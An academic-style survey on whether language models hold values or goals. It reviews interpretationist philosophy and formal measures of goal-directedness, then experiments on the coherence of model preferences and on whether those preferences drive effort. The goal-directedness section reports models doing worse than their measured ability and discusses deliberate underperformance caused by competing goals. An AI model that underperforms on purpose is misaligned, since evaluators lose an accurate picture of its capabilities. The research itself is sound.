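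Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the name could get its reference from the people who trained the model, built it, wrote the prompt or read the answer, and find problems with each suggestion. They conclude that if interpretationism is true, such cases are direct evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, so anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become somewhat more confident that models have them. But the example is weak evidence about values, because the intention lasts for one conversation at most and serves a user's request.

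Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, programs that combine a language model with files for its observations, goals and plans. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. The developers gave one agent the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent then met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without the goal, little would unify these conversations or explain why the party took shape.

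The design stance is a stronger alternative here than it is for a chess computer. The agent's description stated the goal in plain English, and the program supplied it to the language model when the agent made plans, so an engineer who had read the description could have expected a party. But to predict the conversations, she would still have had to ask what someone who wanted a good party would do. The example therefore supports attributing a goal to the agent, but it gives less support to attributing a value, because the developers could have given the agent a different goal by editing a line of text.

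The philosopher Keith Frankish applies the intentional stance more narrowly. He compares a chatbot to a chess computer, which can be interpreted as wanting only to win at chess. A chatbot, he suggests, plays a single language game, whose aim is to contribute suitably to a conversation. On this interpretation, a model that speaks up for animals is only making a suitable contribution, and its words are no evidence that it cares about them. An interpretation on which the model does care about animals would make different predictions about conversations that would go more smoothly if the model dropped the subject. Frankish's interpretation also fits chatbots better than it fits agents that work for hours without talking to anyone.

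### The character as the pattern

Interpreters also disagree about what has the beliefs and desires. Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting companion users seem to talk to is an illusion, because a different data center may process each message in a conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) reply in *What's it like to be a chat?* that he should look instead at the character, such as the helpful assistant or a pirate, that the user and the model sustain together. They think this character is the real pattern.

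Keeling and Street begin with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Roberta may be kind, so Callum predicts the game much better by tracking what the queen wants, such as order at court, than by relying on what Roberta wants. Keeling and Street conclude that the queen is a real pattern with a mind distinct from Roberta's. If Roberta left and a language model took over her part with a transcript of the game, the queen would still scold the bard. A character in a chat can likewise persist when the chat moves to another data center.

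An obvious objection is that Frodo Baggins would then have a mind too. Keeling and Street answer that Frodo's story is already written, and no process is running that could determine what he would do in a new situation. They also consider Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Any reply from Wilson comes from the castaway's imagination, whereas a character in a chat can refuse a request or take the conversation somewhere the user did not expect.

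These answers explain why the queen is more useful for prediction than Frodo or Wilson, but they will not persuade anyone who doubts that the queen wants anything. When Roberta and Callum put the game away, nobody seems to be left with an unsatisfied desire for order. Keeling and Street set aside whether interpretationism is true, and readers may well take the queen as a reason to reject its pure version.

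If values belong to the characters a network plays rather than to the network itself, the same network can play a character that values animals in one conversation and a character that despises them in the next. It would then be a mistake to ask which attitude belongs to the network. The default assistant that developers train a model to play is the character that most plausibly has lasting values, because it appears in very many conversations and may show the same concerns in most of them.

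### Evidence of agency or a useful fiction

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) thinks that Dennett makes agency depend too much on the interpreter. He proposes that the success of the intentional stance is good evidence that a system is an agent, but is not what makes it one. Gravity helps us explain how objects move, which is evidence that gravity exists. In the same way, if we need to attribute goals to an AI system to explain what it does, that is evidence that it has them. List adds that it doesn't count against this that the system can be described at a lower level in terms of algorithms, since people can also be described at a lower level in terms of neurons.

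Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, are more cautious. They present the intentional stance as treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires. They consider whether the system really has them a separate question, which they want to answer by examining how it is organized and what it can do. On this reading, someone can use the stance every day without committing to a view of what the system is. They worry about the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot that users credited with far more understanding than it had. Cappelen and Dever argue that this impression soon disappears with ELIZA but not with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might only make the illusion stronger.

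An interpretationist can reply to this worry that the test is whether predictions come true, not whether the system impresses people. A user who believed that ELIZA understood her would have made many false predictions about what it would type next. But this shows only that the stance works better for current models than for ELIZA, and Freire and colleagues can accept that.

In 1971, Dennett came close to treating talk of a computer's beliefs as a mere convenience. He wrote that it made no difference to a prediction whether one called the computer's states beliefs or something else. By 1981, he thought predictive success was neither a mere convenience nor evidence of something further. Goal reductionists in AI safety, who hold that talk of goals only sorts patterns of behavior, take a similar position.

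Whether valuing is graded depends partly on which of these readings is right. If having a value consists in being predictable in a certain way, then a model that is more predictable in that way may have more of the value. If predictability is only evidence of a value, as List holds, then greater predictability makes it more certain that the model has the value but doesn't mean the model has more of it, so having a value could still be all or nothing.

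### Quasi-desires

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers introduces terms for discussing questions about models that do not depend on whether their desires are real. A system has a quasi-desire for something if we can interpret the system, based on its behavior, as desiring that thing. Quasi-beliefs work in the same way. This view, which he calls quasi-interpretivism, leaves open whether a system with quasi-desires really desires anything, so it is not a theory of desire. Dennett could hold that a model's quasi-desires are real desires and Searle could deny it, while both agreed about which quasi-desires the model has. Chalmers attributes these states to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. Like Keeling and Street, he does not attribute them to the network.

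Models sometimes contradict themselves, which makes them harder to interpret. Chalmers thinks a core of consistency is enough for a model to have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. This is reasonable, since people also contradict themselves and we can usually still tell what they want.

One complaint is that it takes too little to have a quasi-desire. A robot vacuum that returns to its charger when its battery runs low behaves as if it wanted to recharge, so it has a quasi-desire. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, makes the point with ELIZA, which one could describe as having a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. To Congdon, the difference between ELIZA and a current language model feels like one of quality rather than degree. Congdon also thinks philosophers must eventually determine whether models have beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

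Chalmers can accept that the vacuum has quasi-desires, because he did not design the term to exclude simple machines. The case of ELIZA is less clear. Someone curious about a person would remember her answers and build on them, but ELIZA mostly turned the user's last sentence into a question, so attributing curiosity to it predicts little. More seriously, quasi-desires do not separate values from habits. We can interpret the model that ends every answer with a summary as desiring summaries, so it has a quasi-desire for them unless we also require the interpretation to predict something new.

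A single label can also hide how uneven a model's behavior is. The model that praises animal welfare and then ignores it in a task is consistent within conversation, and an interpreter who had read only its conversations would attribute to it a quasi-desire to protect animals. A farmer who relied on this description and let the model manage her barns would find that it ignored the animals' welfare. The interpreter could instead attribute a quasi-desire to speak well of animals in conversation. That description is more accurate, but it is little more than a report of what the model says.

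### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave a famous objection to all views on which the right behavior is enough for having a mind. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that two people could have by typing for an hour, and store the list in a machine. Whenever a user types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins the same way and types the next line. The machine would converse as well as a person, but Block thought that it would have no more intelligence than a toaster and that the only intelligence involved would be the programmers'.

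The example also applies to values. The programmers could keep only conversations in which one speaker defends animals, and have the machine give that speaker's lines. An observer would predict the machine's behavior best by attributing a concern for animals to it. But the machine only matches strings of letters, and any concern for animals would be the programmers'.

Many people reply that nobody could build such a machine. Even if a user had only a thousand sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, which is far too few, there would be 1,000^30 = 10^90 possible conversations after thirty turns, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. In *True Believers*, Dennett used a similar explosion of possibilities to argue that the brain must rely on compact, general principles of representation, because it is finite yet can keep learning new behavior almost without limit.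 So in practice, sensible behavior in enough different situations is very good evidence that a system is not just looking up its answers.

Block can accept this, because he was asking what intelligence is, and a machine that is merely too large to build can still be a counterexample to a definition. An interpretationist could insist that the machine does have beliefs and desires, which is consistent but hard to believe. She could instead require that the behavior not come from a list of stored answers, which would make her a supplemented interpretationist. This requirement is sensible and much weaker than Fodor's, but it concedes that what happens inside a system matters. Two systems could then behave alike in every situation even though only one had values.

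A language model cannot be a complete table of this kind, because it has far too few parameters to store a separate answer for every possible conversation. But it could have memorized sympathetic answers about familiar animals, just as Nanda and colleagues' network at first memorized sums. Block's objection therefore still applies on a smaller scale to an interpreter who tests only familiar cases, since the model might have memorized those answers.

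## Can the degree be measured?

If a model wants something to the extent that attributing the desire helps to predict what it does, researchers should be able to calculate how much the attribution helps. Several groups have tried to measure how far a system behaves as if it had a given goal. They call this agency or goal-directedness rather than valuing. A good measure would still help the degree view, because weighting the marks of valuing has not produced a scale that everyone has reason to accept.

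### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) builds on Dennett's stances by comparing two kinds of description. A device description specifies how a system responds to each input, and an agent description specifies its goal. For a thermostat, the device description ("if the room is too cold, start heating") is about as simple as the agent description ("keep the room near the set temperature"). For the neural network that chose moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the device description is a very long list of numbers, but the agent description is short ("it wants to win").

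Their method starts with even odds that a system is an agent or a device and updates them with Bayes' rule:

probability that it is an agent = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behavior under the agent model, averaged over all the goals the model allows. D is the probability of the same behavior under the device model, averaged over all the rules that model allows.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. Under the device model, the triangle reacts only to its last move and whatever is in front of it. Under the agent model, it heads for one of the balloons but sometimes makes mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as likely under the agent model as under the device model, which gives a probability of 0.999 that it was an agent. The method classified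 running in circles and turning at every wall as device behavior. It still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough.

One result depended heavily on whether the agent model allowed goals to change. The triangle set off toward one balloon, then turned around and went to another. If an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, the device model explained this path better, but if agents could occasionally change goals, the agent model explained it far better. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's assumptions and background knowledge.

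The result is also a probability, which is different from a degree. A triangle that moved at random had a 0.08 probability of being an agent, but that doesn't make it 8 percent of an agent. Suppose each step of a path is 1.35 times as likely on the agent model as on the device model. After 10 steps the probability that the triangle is an agent is 0.95, and after 30 steps it is 0.9999. The triangle has behaved the same way throughout, so the number mostly reflects how long someone has been watching.

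### How well a goal predicts a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure that they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It is the amount by which a goal improves predictions of a system's choices, compared with guessing at random. Since imperfect agents can have goals too, MEG needs a prediction for every level of success. For each level, it uses the policy that reaches that level while being as random as possible in every other respect, so that the prediction assumes nothing more than it has to. In slightly simplified notation, the definition is:

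MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log (1/n) ) ]

In this formula, m ranges over those maximally random policies, and m(d | s) is the probability that m assigns to decision d in situation s. There are n options, so a random guess is correct with probability 1/n. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

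Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right. It can smell which side the cheese is on and moves toward it or away from it. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The maximally random policies then go toward the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues it. A β of 0 amounts to tossing a coin. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90 percent of the time. Its score takes three steps to calculate:

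1. The policy that predicts the mouse best also goes to the cheese 90 percent of the time, which makes β equal to ln 3, or about 1.10.
2. The average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's choices is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325. For random guessing it is ln 0.5 = −0.693.
3. The score is the difference, 0.693 − 0.325, or about 0.37 nats.

The same calculation gives these scores for other mice:

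| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| never | 0.69 |
| 10 percent of the time | 0.37 |
| 50 percent | 0 |
| 80 percent | 0.19 |
| 90 percent | 0.37 |
| always | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids cheese scores as high as one that always goes to it, because its choices are just as predictable from the cheese's location. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the avoiding mouse a negative score instead.

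They interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal rather than acting at random. Evidence accumulates over trials, so a mouse that finds the cheese 80 percent of the time in ten separate trials scores 1.93, nearly three times the score of a mouse that always finds it but is tested only once. Evidence also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In one experiment, a simulated agent on a grid had to reach a goal region while wind pushed it toward a cliff. The best possible policy scored 37.8 when the region was one square long and 18.9 when it was four squares long, because a larger region is easier to reach by luck. The lower score probably doesn't mean that the agent wanted to reach the larger region half as much.

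The score depends even more on which outcomes researchers choose to consider. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest score for the goal of doing exactly that. The model that ends every answer with a summary would therefore get a perfect score for the goal of writing summaries, just as it counts as desiring them on the simplest action-based theory of desire. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would not be very informative. A better test would use an outcome in the world, such as whether the user learns the main points.

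Even with a suitable outcome, MEG covers only the situations in which researchers observe the system. Dennett's mouse with the fixed routine of four steps and a push would score as high as a hungry one until someone moved the bar. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses changes like this to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently and it was aware of the change. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. (The thermostat together with its designers is one, since they would have built it differently.) A language model's parameters are fixed while people use it, but it can choose differently when a prompt explains that something has changed, so it might pass this test, which gives a yes or no answer rather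 than a number.

### Effort and ability

A mouse that finds the cheese 80 percent of the time might not care much about cheese, or it might have a poor sense of smell. MEG gives it 0.19 either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve:

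goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full − random)

"Actual" is the model's average result on a task, "random" is the result of choosing actions at random, and "full" is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose that random choice earns 10 points, full use of the model's abilities would earn 80, and the model earns 45. Its goal-directedness is (45 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 35 / 70 = 0.5. A weaker model that earns 45 points when 45 is the most it could earn has a goal-directedness of 1.

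Finding out what a model could do is the difficult part. Everitt and colleagues split tasks into parts and tested each part separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, using measurements with random errors. In a separate test, it only had to estimate the height of one block, which it could measure any number of times. The researchers used its errors in that test to simulate how tall a tower it would build if it measured equally well during the larger task.

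Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement did not bring it close to what it could do. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models and not only about the tasks. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results are now more useful as a test of the method than as a guide to current systems.

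The method assumes that models make a full effort on the small tests. If a model is careless there too, researchers will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. In the example with 45 points, estimating full ability at 60 instead of 80 would raise the goal-directedness score from 0.5 to 35 / 50 = 0.7.

The scores also concern only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish on time, which conflicts with careful measuring. A low score could therefore result from a competing goal. If the woman committed to animal welfare had to write advertisements for a steakhouse, she might do it badly on purpose, and her low score would reflect her values.

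### Measuring goals from the inside

A score could also come from a model's internal activity. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, define goal-directedness as a ratio. One version takes the probability that a policy results from picking a goal at random and pursuing it well, and divides it by the probability that the policy results from picking a policy at random. For language models, they trained a classifier to approximate a similar ratio from internal activity. They gave some copies of Meta's Llama 2 feedback on every word or word fragment in solutions to math problems, and gave other copies feedback on only one, chosen at random. They treated sparse feedback as the language-model counterpart of having a few distant goals. The classifier learned to tell the copies apart. On models trained on a different set of problems, its scores were highest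 for those with feedback on one fragment, lower for those with feedback on ten, and lowest for those with feedback on all of them.

Sparse feedback leaves a trace that a classifier can detect. Detecting it doesn't show that the model is goal-directed, because grading one word of each solution may not give a model any goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goals can be detected inside a network. They trained up to a thousand small networks to do one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that they failed because networks can implement the same goal in too many different ways. The experiment is weak evidence about language models, because the classifiers read the networks' weights, whereas Xu and Rivera's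 read internal activity, and because it is doubtful that a network for sorting points has a goal.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined evidence from behavior and internal activity. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, navigate text mazes, and trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct in the reconstructed one. The model may have been heading for the exit using an inaccurate map, in which case a score based on the real maze would underestimate its goal-directedness. But overall, the model's moves fit the real maze slightly better than the reconstruction. The moves also did not change when the researchers edited the internal activity where the probe had read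 it, one layer at a time, so it is unclear whether the model was using the map that the probe found.

Some mazes also had a key but no door for it to open. When two routes to the exit were equally short and one passed the key, the model picked up the key about two times in three. A score for reaching the exit would not reflect this attraction, because both routes are equally good.

### The missing cheese

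Rajcic and Søgaard claim more broadly that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their examples is a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese, so searching for cheese and wandering at random are equally good strategies.

MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so every mouse in the maze is as directed toward cheese as it could be. This is a serious problem for anyone who takes the score to measure how much the mouse wants cheese. The woman committed to animal welfare does not care less about hens on days when nothing she does affects them. The problem is much less serious if MEG measures evidence, because an empty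 maze provides no evidence about whether a mouse likes cheese.

Another difficulty is how finely to specify a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether it wants it now or would accept some later, and whether it only wants to stop being hungry. In a maze where cheese is the only food, all these goals predict the same moves and get the same score. Adding a piece of bread would separate wanting cheese from wanting food, but would leave other distinctions untested. Likewise, a model that always picks the egg supplier with the fewest hens per cage might be aiming at space for the hens, healthier hens or compliance with the law.

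This happens with people too, and it doesn't make their desires unreal. Dennett's customer wants baked beans without wanting any exact number of them. A score can be informative about a coarse goal even if no score could determine every finer one. The objection does show that a goal-directedness score means little until someone states which outcomes it covers.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make the same point about agency in general in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. To measure a system's agency, an observer has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and which goals are meaningful. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could count as pursuing that temperature. Abel and colleagues call such a set of decisions a reference frame. Speed in physics is also relative to a reference frame, and it is objective once the frame is fixed. But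 physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has such rules for agency scores. Abel and colleagues also leave open how to choose a frame.

### Preferences and mistakes

Even when everyone agrees on the outcomes, behavior does not reveal what a system prefers unless we assume something about how it makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behavior as the product of a reward function, which represents what the system wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Suppose a program always buys free-range eggs instead of eggs from caged hens. At least four combinations fit:

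| What the program wants | How it chooses | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| hens outdoors | takes the option that best achieves what it wants | free-range eggs |
| hens in cages | takes the option that worst achieves what it wants | free-range eggs |
| nothing | buys free-range eggs whatever it wants | free-range eggs |
| to perform the act of buying free-range eggs | takes the option that best achieves what it wants | free-range eggs |

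Watching the program for longer does not help, because all four combinations can be made to agree in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest combination does not work either, if we measure simplicity in a reasonable programming language. Turning the first combination into the second takes only two minus signs, one in front of the reward and one in front of the planner, so the two are about equally simple. Combinations like the last two are among the simplest possible.

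They also argue, without claiming a proof, that simplicity would wrongly favor these empty accounts over a realistic account of a person. The realistic account is more complicated because it has to include her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate and why it affects what she will pay for wine less.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, questioned whether the result matters in practice. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and Russell thought it would be ridiculous to suggest that Kasparov had been trying to lose and failed. Armstrong answers in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences* that he has tried to lose to his young daughter and failed, because she didn't notice the trick he had left open for her. We interpret the two games differently because we know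 that Kasparov was playing for prize money and that parents sometimes let their children win. Armstrong and Mindermann call such background beliefs normative assumptions, and Armstrong's later post suggests that language models could supply them, because they have absorbed so many from human writing.

Measures of goal-directedness build in assumptions of this kind. MEG assumes that an agent's failures are random slips, which become rarer as more is at stake. Giving the mouse that avoids cheese a negative score assumes that it dislikes cheese, rather than that it likes cheese and always chooses badly. That is uncontroversial, but the right assumption is less clear when a model picks the kinder egg supplier except when the user is in a hurry. If hurry causes the model to make mistakes, it may be fully committed to the hens' welfare. If it prefers quick service to their welfare, it is less committed.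 Both assumptions are reasonable, and they lead to different scores.

Behavior is also an imperfect guide to what a system will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent acts on an internal model of the world and derives theoretical limits on how well its past behavior can predict what it will do in an unfamiliar environment.

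### Goal-directedness without valuing

A chess program is highly directed toward winning, but few people would say that it values winning. These scores mainly measure how far a goal guides action, which is only one mark of valuing. They do not measure whether a system responds to reasons, whether its goal fits with its other attitudes, or whether it would endorse the goal on reflection. Everitt and colleagues' measure is especially far from a measure of values, because a model that works hard at any task in its prompt will score high whether it is told to build towers or to knock them down. A high score may be evidence that the model is diligent or obedient, but a value would have to persist when the instructions changed.

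Competing values, by contrast, can make the score too low. Suppose the woman committed to animal welfare buys the kinder eggs nine times out of ten, and the tenth time buys another brand because it is the only one her sick father can eat. If the utility function used to compute MEG includes only the hens' welfare, she scores 0.37 per choice, the same as a mouse that goes the wrong way one time in ten for no reason. If the utility function also includes her father's needs, it predicts every choice and she scores 0.69. To measure one value properly, researchers therefore need a fairly complete list of the others. One way to try to get such a list is to fit a utility function to a language model's choices over many outcomes.

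Researchers could adapt these measures to values. For example, they could give a model many jobs that do not mention animals, and calculate how much assuming it cares about animals improves predictions of its choices after taking the assigned goal into account. A score that stayed high across new jobs and circumstances would be evidence that the concern is stable and influences what the model does. The score would still not measure most of what Scheffler includes in valuing.

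### What a continuous score can settle

MacDermott and colleagues count MEG's continuity as an advantage over Kenton and colleagues' test, because it suits the gradualist view of agents that inspired MEG. This gives gradualists a reason to choose MEG, but it isn't evidence for gradualism. The formula gives a number for every probability from 0 to 1, so its results would vary smoothly even if some systems had goals and others had none. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues' test would give yes-or-no answers even if agency came in degrees.

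A defender of the cutoff view can accept every score. She can treat a score as evidence that a system has a goal, as List does with predictive success, or as a measure of how strongly the system pursues a goal it already has.

An interpretationist has more reason to take the scores at face value, but even she has to deal with the fact that a mouse scores higher for wanting cheese after ten trials than after one. She could do this by dividing the score by the number of choices. She also has to choose which outcomes to consider and how to model mistakes.

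The scores could still help decide between the views if researchers measured many systems in the same way and compared the results with other signs of valuing. If most systems fell into two groups, and those in the higher group also responded to reasons and kept their goals when circumstances changed, that would suggest a sharp transition, like water freezing. If the systems were spread evenly and the signs varied independently, the cutoff view would have to rely on some feature that none of the tests detect. A sample of eight models on a block-stacking task is far too small to show which pattern holds.

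## What do experiments on language models show?

Most experiments on what language models value have tested three of the marks of valuing: how stable a preference is, how well it fits the model's other preferences, and whether it guides the model's behavior. The competing views of the boundary predict different relationships among these marks.

### What each view predicts

If valuing is a cluster of marks with a common cause, the marks should rise together. For example, an unusually stable preference should also be unusually likely to affect action. If the marks are separate, unconnected dimensions, a high score on one should be a poor guide to the others. The degree view is compatible with either result. If a real line separates values from mere regularities, dispositions should fall into two groups, one with low scores on most marks and one with high scores, though a few borderline cases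 could lie between them.

These predictions overlap, because a sharp line can also produce a strong correlation between marks. Suppose researchers score 100 dispositions on two marks. Half average 0.2 on both marks and half average 0.8, and within each half the two scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance between the halves is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance within them is 0.1² = 0.01, so the correlation across all 100 dispositions is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9, even though the marks are unrelated within each half. Researchers would need to look at the distribution of the scores to find out whether there is a sharp line.

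Since the cluster view is about dispositions, the best evidence for it would come from comparing many dispositions of the same model. In a comparison across models, two marks could both be higher in more capable models even if nothing connected them within any single model, just as children's vocabularies and shoe sizes both increase with age although neither affects the other.

### How coherent are the answers?

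The best-known evidence that models have values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They asked about each pair 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time. They then treated the utility of each outcome as varying randomly around an average, and looked for the averages and variances that best reproduced each model's choices:

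probability of choosing x over y = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. Suppose saving ten dogs has an average utility of 1, a stranger receiving some money has an average utility of 0, and both variances are 0.5. The model should choose the dogs with probability Φ(1), or about 84 percent.

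Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on pairs they had left out of the fitting. The utilities predicted 92.0 percent of GPT-4o's choices, compared with 50.3 percent for a simulated model that answered at random. Accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Circular preferences, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, also became rarer as scores rose, and the largest models had them in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples. Some preferences were ones no developer would intend. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

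Mazeika and colleagues concluded from these results that models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Coherence and decisiveness increased together, but both were measured from the same multiple-choice answers. Another test used open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. This shows that the preferences extend beyond one question format, although the models still only had to give an answer.

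Models' preferences are also less coherent than they first appeared. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) took 100 of these outcomes and made seven versions of each, from worst to best. One set runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. When models compared two versions of the same outcome, they ranked them correctly 97.3 percent of the time. The models also compared each version with a fixed alternative, such as saving one alligator from death. A coherent model should choose a better version over the alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse one. On average, models did so across all seven versions in only 59.5 percent of cases.

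This test is demanding because one reversal anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. In the alligator example, the researchers asked about each step 20 times, so an option a model would choose half the time in the long run could easily come out at 40 or 60 percent. The general trend was usually in the right direction. But the differences between models are too large to be only noise. GLM-4.5 passed 10.1 percent of the time before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and 79.5 percent afterward in its best configuration. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 percent, while GPT-5.4 scored below the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Size alone doesn't explain coherence, and training as an assistant seems to matter a great deal.

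Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, studied stability on a larger scale by asking each of 106 models 150,000 questions and comparing the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. A model's answers varied from one repetition to the next but stayed around a stable center, which the researchers call rigidity. For 11 of 21 representative models, the spread was smaller than in any national group.

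Zhang and colleagues define a model's values as a latent, stable preference structure that its judgments reflect across contexts. By that definition, they answer yes to the question in their title, but the definition leaves out action. Some of their evidence for rigidity comes from a task only loosely connected to values, in which models predict which emoji belongs with a message. They also found that models form tight groups away from most people, but these groups reflect what the models favor, so they are not evidence of a line between valuing and not valuing.

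### Weak and strong preferences

Average results can hide how much a preference depends on how someone asks. Nottingham's *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions* quotes Daniel Paleka's distinction between strong and weak preferences. A strong preference persists across reasonable changes in context, wording and framing, while a weak one is a statistical tendency that appears over many trials but can flip when conditions change. Paleka describes these as the ends of a spectrum.

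A model could choose to save the dogs 95 percent of the time when that option comes first and 45 percent of the time when it comes second. The average over both orders is 70 percent, so the fitted utilities would rank the dogs higher and correctly predict the average. Yet swapping the options would reverse the model's usual choice. Fitted utilities can therefore predict held-out pairs accurately even when the model's preferences are weak. Nottingham concludes that a utility function is not a very useful description of how models decide, and suggests considering the many states a model can be in, each with its own probabilities for what comes next.

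The distinction treats stability as a mark of values, but one that comes in degrees. Even a strong preference may not count as a value if the model never acts on it.

### Offering models what they prefer

People usually work harder for something they value. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities for seven models over four kinds of outcome: saving the lives of people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals of various species, and political policies. The fitted rankings predicted held-out choices with 94.4 percent accuracy on average, so by the usual standard the preferences were highly coherent.

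The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese into English. The prompt described each task as a competition and promised that, if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Every model did each task in pairs, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three language models, which did not see what the sponsor had promised, decided which text was better. For comparison, Zhou and Ackerman varied other parts of the prompt in the same way:

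| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first text won | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| highly ranked outcome | low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| strong encouragement to try hard | no encouragement | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| model described as "world-class" | model described as "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| harmful outcome | no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

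The first result, from 8,400 pairs of texts, is no better than chance. When Zhou and Ackerman looked separately at each of the 28 combinations of model and task, they found that encouragement reliably improved the writing in 25 of them, while a preferred outcome did not reliably improve it in any. Encouragement also made incident reports about 66 words longer on average, compared with less than two words for a preferred outcome.

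The harmful outcomes are the most informative comparison. Zhou and Ackerman chose them because developers had probably trained models against them, not from any model's own ranking. After they removed outright refusals, the remaining texts were still worse than those written when nothing was at stake, so a sentence about what the sponsor would fund can change how well a model writes. Some dispositions therefore changed the models' behavior in the same setting where the elicited rankings did not. Judged by whether it guides action, these models' aversion to causing harm is a better candidate for a value than their ranking of nationalities.

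That aversion might still not amount to a value. Training a model to refuse harmful requests could also make it write worse whenever a prompt mentions harm, whether or not the writing would contribute to that harm. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could mention the same harm in a prompt where good writing would prevent it. If a model is averse to the harm itself, its writing should improve.

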